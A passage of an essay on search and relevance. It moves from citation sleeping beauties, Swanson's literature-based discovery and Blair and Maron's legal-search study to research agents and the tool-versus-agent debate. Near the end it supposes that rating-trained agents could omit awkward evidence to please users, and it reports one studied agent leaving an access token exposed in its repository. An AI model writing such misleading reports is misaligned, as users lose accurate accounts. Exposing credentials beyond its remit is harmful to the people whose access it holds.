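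Studies of longer tasks suggest that people work out what they need as they go. Carol Kuhlthau followed students through research assignments and found that their uncertainty fell as their understanding grew. Almost anything on the subject may be useful to a student until they settle on an angle, which makes much of it irrelevant. This fits Vakkari and Hakala's finding that students became stricter about references as their research proposals took shape. A search engine that learned from students' early choices would be relying on judgements they might soon withdraw.

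### Papers that nobody used for decades

Even a person with a definite need can fail to recognise a useful item. Whole fields also seem to overlook papers that later become important. Researchers call such a paper a *sleeping beauty* if it is rarely cited for many years and then suddenly cited often.

Earlier studies identified these papers with arbitrary thresholds, such as ten years of sleep. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the thresholds with a "beauty coefficient". Let c(t) be the number of citations a paper receives t years after publication, and let m be the year in which it receives the most. A straight line runs from its citations in year 0 to its citations in year m:

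ℓ(t) = c(0) + t × (c(m) − c(0)) / m.

The coefficient adds up how far the paper falls below this line in each year, divided by that year's citations, or by 1 if it has none:

B = Σ (ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t)), for t from 0 to m.

If a paper has no citations for ten years and then 20 in year 10, the line rises by 2 a year, so B = 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. If the 20 citations come in year 20 instead, B is 190. A paper whose citations rise steadily from 0 to 20 follows the line exactly and has a B of 0. A paper "awakens" in the year when its citation curve is furthest from the line.

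Ke and colleagues calculated B for about 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences. These are five of the 15 highest scores.

| Paper | Subject | Published | Awakened | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freundlich | How dissolved substances stick to surfaces | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman | How to make graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Pearson | Principal component analysis, a way to summarise many measurements with a few | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
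| Wilson | How to estimate the uncertainty of a proportion | 1927 | 1999 | 2,736 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen | Whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

Chance doesn't explain such scores. One physics paper from 1951 had a B of 1,722, but when the researchers randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping their order in time, no paper scored above 30.

The researchers concluded that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, while *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition "more or less rare". These descriptions are compatible because most papers have a low B, but the scores rise continuously to the extreme cases, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from other papers. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding by Anthony van Raan, who coined the term "sleeping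 beauty", that a deeply sleeping paper's chance of awakening drops rapidly as the sleep gets longer.

Citations are an imperfect record of use, because scientists often use a well-known method without citing the paper that introduced it. Citations to 13 of the top 15 papers began to rise sharply between 1994 and 2007. The growing number of publications and the arrival of online archives may partly explain that timing.

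About 80% of the 1,000 most extreme sleeping beauties (papers that go largely unnoticed for years before being widely cited) received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. For example, Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a conflict within a small group attracted little notice for about 30 years, until network scientists began using his data to test programs that find communities in networks. Nobody had such a program to test in 1977, so his first readers hadn't misjudged the paper.

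Two different failures can therefore produce the same citation record. Either a paper would have helped its early readers and they didn't see it, or the people it would help had not yet come along. Since relevance is a relation to a need, a search engine of 1980 that ranked Zachary's paper low would have served its users well. Even in the same period, different groups can start citing a paper independently of each other. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated one beauty coefficient from citations in papers and another from citations in patents, for a cohort of 852,919 papers. The correlation between the two was only 0.09.

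Engines that rank by links, citations or clicks are especially likely to miss "sleeping beauties", papers that go largely unnoticed for years before they are recognized. Such a paper starts with few links, citations or clicks, so it ranks low and fewer people see it. Standard models of citation have the same feedback and predict that a paper without early citations will never get many, so they can't account for sleeping beauties. An engine that compares meanings could still find the paper, but only for someone who already knows what to ask.

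### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Zachary's paper contained what network scientists wanted, but sometimes no single document contains the answer, although the published literature as a whole implies it. In *Untangling Text Data Mining*, Marti Hearst points out that a system which returns a requested document hasn't discovered anything, because the document's author already knew what was in it.

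In 1986, Swanson described a connection that the literature implied but that apparently no author had written down. Articles on Raynaud's syndrome reported that patients tend to have abnormally viscous blood and platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, that clump together. Articles on fish oil reported that one of its fatty acids, eicosapentaenoic acid, makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, he found the connection by going through article titles by hand.

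He called such information *undiscovered public knowledge*. Anyone could read it, but few people had a reason to read both parts. In 1987 he compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients, and reported that no citations or other bibliographic clues linked the two sets.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, set out two conditions for finding more such cases. Two literatures are *complementary* if together they reveal something useful that neither reveals alone. They are *noninteractive* if neither cites the other and other articles don't cite them together. Complementary literatures usually have the following structure, with fish oil as A, blood viscosity as B and Raynaud's syndrome as C:

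- one literature reports that A affects B
- another reports that B affects C
- so A might affect C.

This is the *A-B-C model*. Neither report supports the conclusion alone, and together they make it only a guess. If thick blood is a consequence of Raynaud's syndrome and not a cause, fish oil could thin the blood and leave the fingers just as cold. The direction of each effect also matters, because the same three terms would be connected if fish oil made blood thicker, but the physician should then warn her patient against it.

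Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested the idea in a controlled trial with 32 patients, which they reported in 1988 and described in full in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor the investigators knew which. The researchers cooled the patients' hands in water and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

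Fish oil helped patients with *primary* Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease, but not those with *secondary* Raynaud's, which accompanies another condition. Before treatment, the researchers could bring on an attack in 11 of the primary patients who took fish oil. At a later visit, they couldn't do so in five of those 11, compared with one of nine who took olive oil.

Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented the trial as support for his main point, that unconnected literatures are a potential source of new knowledge. The trial does support the claim that his hypothesis was worth testing, but it was small. The researchers who ran it said they expected a benefit because the fatty acids help blood vessels respond when blood is in short supply. The trial leaves open whether viscosity had anything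 to do with the improvement.

In 1985, a perfect search engine could have given the physician every article on treating Raynaud's syndrome, but none of them would have proposed fish oil. Link analysis would also have failed, because nobody had connected the two subjects.

### Why there are too many connections

A program can find A-B-C chains quickly, but it finds far too many. Scientists cope with a growing literature by splitting into specialties, each small enough for its members to follow. With n specialties, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be complementary. Doubling the specialties from 10,000 to 20,000 roughly quadruples the pairs, from about 50 million to about 200 million. Swanson and Smalheiser call this a "combinatorial explosion" of unnoticed connections and think it may matter more than the growth of the literature.

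The number of chains grows in the same way. Suppose articles connect Raynaud's syndrome with 200 bodily changes, and connect each of these with 500 foods, drugs or habits. That makes 100,000 chains. Most are useless, because they pass through something as general as "blood" or "stress", or because the link they suggest is already well known. If one chain in 10,000 is worth a clinical trial, only ten of the 100,000 are.

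Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help with the sorting. The user chooses a problem, C, and the program suggests candidates for A. The user picks one or proposes her own. The program then collects the titles of articles on A and on C from MEDLINE, which then held 8 million medical records, and lists the words that occur in both sets. Finally, it shows the user the matching titles side by side.

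People decide what is interesting at nearly every stage of this process. They choose the disease and choose among the candidates. The program also discards about 5,000 words that its designers considered uninformative. The fish-oil connection would have been harder to find if that list had included "viscosity", but users would have had to read many pointless pairs if "blood" had been left off. The final judgement, recognising which associations are meaningful, needs the most knowledge. Swanson and Smalheiser write that it requires "a high level of subject expertise", and they designed the program to assist people who have it.

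In ten years they published seven hypotheses. The second was that a lack of magnesium might contribute to migraine. Swanson had found 11 indirect connections between the two. One was that magnesium can inhibit a wave of reduced brain activity that may play a part in migraine attacks. More than 12 groups of medical researchers later reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement with supplements. Another hypothesis, based on an indirect connection, was that the drug indomethacin could worsen the thinking of Alzheimer's patients, even though studies suggested it might protect people against the disease.

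Later research supported several of the seven, which is impressive, but we can't work out a success rate without knowing how many connections the two men examined and dropped. Their record does show that the necessary expertise needn't come from practising medicine. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician. *EpiphaNet*, which describes a later tool of this kind, reports that information scientists received Swanson's ideas well but that the ideas had not spread far among biomedical researchers.

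### Literature-based discovery with newer programs

This work grew into a field called *literature-based discovery*. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) divides it into two tasks. In *closed discovery*, the researcher already suspects that fish oil affects Raynaud's syndrome and wants to know how, so the program looks for B. In *open discovery*, she supplies only one end of the chain, and the program proposes the rest.

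Many newer programs first turn the literature into a *knowledge graph*, a network of concepts joined by lines that represent relations. A line may record only that two terms occur in the same article, or a specific relation such as "treats". The program then predicts which lines are missing. Given "fish oil" and "treats", it ranks every disease by how plausibly the disease completes the statement. Neural networks can score each line in a chain separately or the whole chain at once.

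Language models can also use context that a chain of three terms leaves out, such as the dose or the kind of patient. SciMON, one of the systems that Kastrin and colleagues review, writes its hypotheses as full sentences, compares each one with published work, and revises it until it is sufficiently new. But a bad idea can easily be new, and somebody has to decide how much novelty is sufficient.

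Kastrin and colleagues describe the use of language models for discovery as "still emerging" and list validation among the unsolved problems. Traditional systems need experts to check the hypotheses, refine the results and judge their relevance, which makes the work slow. Several recent projects try to reduce this dependence. *HypER* (2025) presents a small language model, with 3.8 billion parameters, that checks whether the literature supports each step in a chain of reasoning. *BioVerge* (2025) is a benchmark for research agents that evaluate their own biomedical hypotheses. Self-evaluation can remove obvious mistakes, but it carries the same risk as a ranker that grades its own results. *Finding New Connections between Concepts from Medline Database Incorporating Domain Knowledge* (2026) still starts from Swanson's model and adds specialist knowledge.

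*FIG-MAC* (2026), which describes a group of cooperating language-model agents, attributes part of the difficulty to retrieval. Most systems that search for scientific papers look for texts similar to the query and often return papers that don't help with the problem. According to the paper, biased retrieval and poorly chosen evidence can make the resulting hypotheses less original, valid and varied. Similarity is an especially bad guide to a connection like Swanson's, because articles on fish oil and on cold fingers share little except a few words about blood.

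It is also hard to test whether a program discovers anything. Researchers often check whether it can reproduce known discoveries, such as that fish oil may help with Raynaud's syndrome, but a language model trained on recent text probably had those discoveries in its training data. A fairer test would supply only the literature up to a certain year and compare the program's proposals with later findings. Even then, a good proposal that nobody had investigated would count as a mistake.

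### Lawyers who thought they had found most of it

The fourth condition can fail even when the other three hold. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) studied defence lawyers whose problem was hard but not open-ended, because they knew what they wanted, recognised it when they saw it and had all of it in the database.

The database held 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, and STAIRS, an IBM system, searched them for specified words. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the lawyers' requests into queries, and a lawyer graded each set of results as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The lawyers had stipulated that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case, and each search ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied.

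For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a random sample of the database would have contained hardly any of the relevant documents that the searches had missed. Blair and Maron instead sampled from parts of the database where they expected to find relevant documents. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them. This method leaves out relevant documents elsewhere in the database, so it gives an upper limit on recall.

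| Measure | Result for 40 requests |
| --- | --- |
| Recall that the lawyers believed they had | Over 75% |
| Average recall measured | 20% |
| Range of recall | 2.8% to 78.7% |
| Average precision measured | 79% |

(The other 11 of the 51 requests served to check the sampling.)

The searches failed because people write about the same thing in different words. One request concerned an event that its critics called an accident, but people who might have been to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. Another request concerned a device that the lawyers knew as "trap correction". It appeared in other documents as the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system", its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and people who tested it in another city called it the "air truck". Blair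 and Maron found these names in more than 40 hours of searching and stopped only because they ran out of time.

A larger database makes this worse. A single common word could return over 10,000 documents, so the searcher added more words to shorten the list, and each added word excluded some relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrate the effect with a simple calculation. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that the searcher thinks of a given word and a 0.7 chance that a relevant document contains it. For a query that requires five such words, the chance of finding a relevant document is

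(0.7 × 0.7)⁵ = 0.028,

if all these events are independent. Two earlier tests, one of them by Swanson, had found full-text search satisfactory, but their collections contained fewer than 760 documents.

The lawyers had no way to notice any of this. About four in five of the documents they received were relevant, and a list of relevant documents looks the same whether or not it is complete. Blair and Maron checked whether the lawyers were mistaking precision for recall, and found that precision was somewhat higher when a lawyer accepted the first set of results (85.4%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

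Some combination of words would have retrieved every relevant document. Blair and Maron compare blaming the searchers for not finding it to selling a combination lock and telling the buyer that finding the combination is his problem.

Current systems match meanings as well as words, so they would connect many of the names that STAIRS missed. But users still see only what the system returns. If the physician finds a drug that warms her patient's fingers, she will probably be satisfied and stop searching. He will then take a second drug to treat the side effects of his migraine pill, and neither will learn that the search missed the safety report.

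### Whether a stake in the outcome would have helped

Someone who agrees with Dreyfus and Haugeland can blame these failures on the tools' lack of concerns. STAIRS returned the documents that matched, but it couldn't worry that the defence might lose, so nothing prompted it to check whether it had found enough. A physician who cares about her patient's pain might have followed up a stray remark about fish oil, but a program that ranks articles on Raynaud's syndrome has no such concern to lead it to other topics.

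But the same failures may show only that the searchers lacked knowledge. The lawyers didn't know what other people had called the accident, and specialists in Raynaud's syndrome didn't know what the fish-oil researchers had measured. If so, a tool that supplied the missing knowledge would have succeeded without caring about anything.

The people in these cases had plenty at stake, and it didn't save them from failing.

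| Case | Who had something at stake | What ended the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The newcomer to classical music | The listener | Hearing examples |
| Sleeping beauties | Scientists who could have used the work | In many cases, a new use in another discipline |
| Fish oil | Patients with painful fingers and their physicians | Reading two literatures together |
| The lawsuit | The defence lawyers and their client | Weeks of searching by researchers who weren't defending the case |

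Dreyfus and Haugeland can accept all of this, because they claim that one needs concerns to tell what matters, not that having concerns guarantees success. But a tool's failures here are weaker evidence for their view, since people who cared did no better with the same information.

Separating the two explanations would require varying what is at stake while keeping knowledge the same. Blair and Maron came close to doing this by accident when they had the lawyers repeat five of the paralegals' searches, to see whether the lawyers would do better at the terminal themselves. The lawyers were responsible for the defence and presumably had more at stake, but both groups knew the case. Average recall was 15.2% for the lawyers and 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five requests are too few to rule out a real advantage, but the lawyers still missed about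 85% of what they needed.

The researchers did much better than the lawyers at finding the missing documents. For one request they added 26 useful words and phrases to the original three. Between them they had over 40 years of experience with information systems, and they could spend a week on one request. They no doubt cared about their experiment, but they didn't have the stake that would make an accident report matter to a defence lawyer. Programs for technology-assisted review have since reached much higher recall, though on other collections. Engineers achieved this by improving how the programs use words and feedback, not by giving them concerns.

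The lack-of-knowledge explanation works less well for the other cases. What the newcomer to classical music comes to care about will determine which recordings are relevant to him, and no amount of information about music settles that in advance. Swanson's method likewise needed somebody to decide that cold fingers were worth investigating, and that a possible treatment was more interesting than the other 99,990 chains. Both cases need someone with concerns, but that can be the listener or the patient. A tool may suggest music or rank hypotheses without sharing those concerns, as long as somebody can respond to what it offers.

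A stake might also help by making people persist. A physician afraid of having missed something will search again, while a program stops when its rules are met. But Blair and Maron's sampling can give the program a rule for when to keep searching. Suppose a search of 40,000 documents returns 100, of which 80 are relevant. The program draws 1,000 of the remaining 39,900 at random, and a lawyer finds that eight of them are relevant. About 0.8% of the 39,900, or 319 documents, are then probably relevant, so recall is about 80/399, or 20%, and the search should continue. The program needs no stake in the case to draw the sample and do this calculation, but somebody still has to judge the sampled documents and decide how many misses the defence can accept.

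## Research agents that search in many steps

Until now the physician has written the queries, read the results and decided when to stop. A research agent is a language-model system that does all three. She gives it her question, and it runs many searches in sequence and returns a report with references. A ranking function only orders the documents it receives, but a research agent also chooses what to look for, so it is a better candidate for having a goal.

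### When a language model reads the results

Research agents build on *retrieval-augmented generation*. A search system finds passages, a program adds them to a language model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer. The physician reads the answer and may never open the documents.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, a tutorial for retrieval researchers, argue that this changes what a search system should aim for. Engineers used to rank documents by topical relevance because they couldn't easily measure utility to a person. When a model reads the results, they can measure how much a document improves the model's answer. For a question whose answer they already know, they run the model with the document and without it:

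utility of a document = quality of the answer with it − quality of the answer without it.

Quality can be measured by how often the answer is correct or by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose the question is whether a certain migraine pill can cause cold fingers, and a model with no documents answers correctly in 60% of runs. With the safety report, accuracy rises to 95%, so the report's utility is +0.35. With the survey of how common Raynaud's syndrome is, accuracy stays at 60%, so the survey's utility is 0. With an early trial of the pill that was too small to detect the side effect, accuracy falls to 40%, so the trial's utility is −0.2. The trial is directly on the topic, and a word-matching ranker would put it near the top.

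An engineer can run thousands of these comparisons without asking any readers, but someone has to supply the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also describe methods that instead use "pseudo answers" written by an advanced model. These methods risk the same circularity as a model that grades its own ranking. If the pseudo answer to the physician's question leaves out the migraine pill, the safety report gets no credit.

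A document's value also depends on which model reads it. A model that learned about the side effect in training gains nothing from the safety report, just as the physician gains nothing from the guideline she read last week. She may still need the report, because she has to check the model's answer before acting on it.

Zhang and colleagues write of a model's "information needs". Some programs infer these needs from words the model produces with low confidence. If the model begins a sentence about the pill's active ingredient and no ingredient gets a high probability, the program writes a query to find the ingredient. The model has a need in the sense that it lacks information required for a task. But the physician set the task, and she and her patient bear the consequences if the answer is wrong. Like clicks, usefulness to the model is a measurable substitute for usefulness to the physician.

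### One question, step by step

Suppose the physician writes to a research agent: "My patient has Raynaud's syndrome and low blood pressure, and takes a daily pill for migraine. Gloves haven't helped. What else should I try?"

The agent begins by splitting the request into smaller questions: which treatments don't affect blood pressure, whether any of them interact with the pill, and whether the pill itself could be causing the problem. She asked only about treatments, so the last question has to come from what the model has learned about how physicians investigate a complaint. The report is judged by her purpose, so if the agent leaves out that last question, the report will fail her even if every sentence in it is true.

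Next it chooses queries, starting with the name of the pill. This search finds the leaflet that names the active ingredient. The agent then searches for that ingredient together with "finger arteries" and finds the pharmacology paper, which never mentions the pill. It needs only two searches to find both documents because the leaflet supplies the term for the second query. A ranker that scores documents one at a time would have missed the pair. This is the evolving search that Bates described, except that a program does the searching instead of a person.

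Developers can train an agent to choose queries with *reinforcement learning*. The agent searches and writes an answer, a scoring procedure rates the answer, and training makes the choices that led to high ratings more likely. The developers' scoring procedure therefore sets the standard for a good query. Zhang and colleagues note that in most such systems the search engine stays fixed and is often as simple as BM25, so the agent learns to word its queries to work around that engine's limits.

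The agent then grades its sources much as other model judges do, according to its instructions and the human judgements that shaped the model. The physician may apply a different standard and, for example, distrust a journal that is often cited in the model's training data.

Finally, the agent has to decide when it has found enough. Another round of searching is worthwhile if

p × B > c,

where p is the chance that it changes the recommendation for the better, B is how much such a change is worth and c is the cost of the round. Suppose the physician would give 200 minutes of her time for a better recommendation, and each round adds one minute to her reading. If p is 2%, the round is worth four minutes and the agent should continue. If p has fallen to 0.2%, it is worth 0.4 minutes and the agent should stop. The agent can estimate p from how much its last few searches turned up. It can't work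 out B from the literature, because B depends on how much the patient suffers and how much the physician minds.

Developers often set a limit on time or money, and within that limit the agent stops when its answer looks complete. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study stopped for a similar reason when they had found about a fifth of the relevant documents.

### Finding a proof and producing one

Since 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom has catalogued on a website the many hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, reported that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems listed there as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced in a post he later deleted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder observed that this sounded as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs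 itself. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. On his website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

Finding the papers was a considerable feat of search, since the person who maintains the catalogue had missed them. An old paper may solve a problem in passing, under another name and in another notation, and a search for Erdős's wording would then fail as the lawyers' searches did. The columnist Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. That understates the search, but she was right that the credit for the proofs belongs to the people who wrote them.

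The research organisation Epoch AI wanted to measure whether models can produce proofs that nobody has written, so it asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He chose 65, and Epoch split two of them to make 68 conjectures in total. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from September. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

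| Model | Conjectures resolved |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 |

These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

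Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and the model resolved three more conjectures. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. But all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures, because most of the money went on failed attempts.

Repetition works here because Lean recognises a success. Astra proved one of the conjectures in one of three attempts. If its chance on each attempt is really 1/3 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one proof in five attempts is

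1 − (2/3)⁵ = 0.87.

Without a checker, five attempts would yield five documents that all look like proofs, and a mathematician would have to read them.

The September scores are already out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks solutions from any source, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29. OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month had settled many of them at once. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". It isn't clear how many problems OpenAI's model attempted without success.

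The agent in Epoch's test could consult 476,000 mathematics papers offline. Adamczewski and Bloom report that access to these papers made no difference to accuracy in an earlier test on other open conjectures. That fits the difference between the two Erdős cases. A collection of papers helps a great deal when one of them contains the answer, but apparently less when none does. The papers may also have made no difference because the models had already learned much of the literature in training.

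All these problems are hard, but people had specified them before any model worked on them. Erdős asked most of the questions, and Bloom decided which were worth answering. Where an entry contained several possible questions, he chose the one that best captured its spirit. The Lean statement then fixed what would count as an answer. But Lean can't be used to judge whether a proof contains a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change in a known method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts can take some time to distinguish such a proof from one with a new idea.

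### Agents with an open-ended research question

Much research has no equivalent of the Lean statement. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two such questions. For each, they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked researchers who had written the paper to review what the agent wrote. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

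Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data receives inputs unlike those expected. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the open web. The authors gave these scores.

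| Criterion | Personas paper | Detector paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents managed nearly all the engineering. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduces every result. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The literature reviews also impressed the reviewers, who found the first hypotheses reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the finished papers cited fewer sources than the originals, with 16 against 52 in one case and 36 against 69 in the other.

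The agents did worst when they had to decide what their results meant and what to try next. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tested six approaches to a detector, rejected all of them within 14 hours on thin evidence, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One of its reviewers, Viet Nguyen, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude this from a few failed attempts.

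Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems as they worked. Across about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But it listed the fatal faults, such as hand-picked test data, among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They usually responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool.

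The agents also misjudged when to stop. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. The researchers then gave both agents an extra day, but this didn't rescue either paper.

To check whether the software around the model was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program, Codex. This time an outer loop restarted the agent with a fresh review whenever it stopped early. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real set of shifted data, whereas the earlier agent had mostly made its own, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

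Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and a failure supports that view. The models they tested are no longer the strongest, and higher reasoning effort had already produced better papers than the pilot runs did. The scores are so low that bias probably doesn't explain them, but a newer model might do considerably better.

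The four conditions of ordinary search show where these cases differ.

| Condition | The physician's agent | Lost Erdős solutions | Open Erdős problems | Research questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody can state the need | In part | Yes | Yes, exactly | The question, but only roughly what would be a good answer |
| Somebody recognises a useful item | She does, if she knows enough | A mathematician who reads the paper | The Lean checker | The original authors, but the agents only in part |
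| The item exists and the system can reach it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Serious misses come to light | Seldom | No, the problem just stays on the list | Yes, since a failed attempt ends without a proof | Only because the authors knew the subject so well |

The missing item can't fully explain the failure on the research questions, because it was also missing for the open Erdős problems. On those problems, the model could test every idea against a fixed statement, whereas the research agents had to judge for themselves whether a null result meant that the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small.

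### Tools and agents

Well before research agents existed, people disagreed about whether a system that only answers questions could be both powerful and safe. Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, didn't recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. The institute expected a future AI to pursue a goal with superhuman ability and wanted to make sure the goal was good. Karnofsky objected that it had neglected another kind of AI, and he gave Google Maps as an example.

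Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky contrasted two sets of instructions that both start by calculating which action A would maximise a quantity P, given the data D. A *tool* then summarises the calculation for the user, while an *agent* carries out A. He thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action and leave out the action. He counted Google Search as a tool, and thought it a category error to say that such a program "wants" anything. A tool might misunderstand a question, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

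Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had already argued that a system which only answers questions still needs goals. He wrote that to find good answers among all possible ones, an AI has to plan how it acquires knowledge, so it "needs goals in order to decide how to think". *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reposts Karnofsky's objection for discussion, includes this passage. Karnofsky found Yudkowsky's argument vague and replied that ordinary software optimises all the time without becoming an agent.

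*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a later look back at the dispute, summarises two points from Yudkowsky's longer reply to the tool proposal in 2012: building a tool AI would be far from trivial, and it isn't obviously how people should or will build advanced AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps can't check every route, so its answer depends on which routes its method finds easily. For harder questions, the program would also need a model of the user to explain its plan. Somebody would then have to define a good explanation mathematically, and a slightly wrong definition could reward the program for what the user ends up believing or doing, whether or not that helps the user.

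Google Maps doesn't have this problem, because the driver's reaction isn't part of the score. A research agent might have it if developers train it on users' ratings of its reports, because the wording of a report can raise its rating. A confident report that leaves out the awkward evidence may get a higher rating from the physician than an honest one. This can happen even if the agent has no concern of its own, since the training only has to reward the wrong thing. Karnofsky's reassurance about deception therefore depends on what the developers reward as well as on whether the program acts. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresented results in their agents' papers and found none. The agents tended to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, so misleading reports aren't inevitable.

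In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents even if tools are safer. Part of the argument is economic. If a person's check takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human can at most double its speed this way, so firms have a reason to remove the human.

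Gwern's less obvious claim is that agents will also be better at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to collect, how long to compute and what to do next can learn more from the same effort. For example, researchers who examine a clinical trial's results as they arrive can often stop with a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Gwern's short proof is that an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so its options include everything a tool can do, and the best choice from a larger set of options is at least as good as the best choice from a smaller one.

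The two searches for the migraine pill show this. A system that had to write all its queries in advance wouldn't know the ingredient's name, so if there were 500 possible ingredients, it would need a query for each.

But the proof concerns the best possible agent, and a real one has to find the good choices. Gwern acknowledges that a real agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Otherwise it may settle on a conclusion too soon. Kirgis and colleagues set a minimum of 48 hours for exploration but let a second program waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, and both of their agents settled on their conclusions well before then. A stricter rule that gave the agents less freedom might have produced better papers.

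Research agents also make Karnofsky's line harder to draw. He assumed that a tool takes its data D as fixed, whereas a research agent adds to D with every search. But he did allow a tool a small, safe set of actions for collecting data, such as querying Google. By that standard, an agent that can only search and report to the physician is still a tool, however many sub-questions it makes up, but one that can also change the patient's prescription is not. The agents in the study could run any program on their machine, rent hardware and send e-mail, and one stored an access token in its code repository, where others might have read it.

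### Whose purpose the sub-questions serve

The physician's agent asked about the pill without being told to, so it did the part of the work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to a search engine's user. It is an open question whether an agent that chooses its own sub-questions must have concerns of its own or can choose them to serve someone else's purpose.

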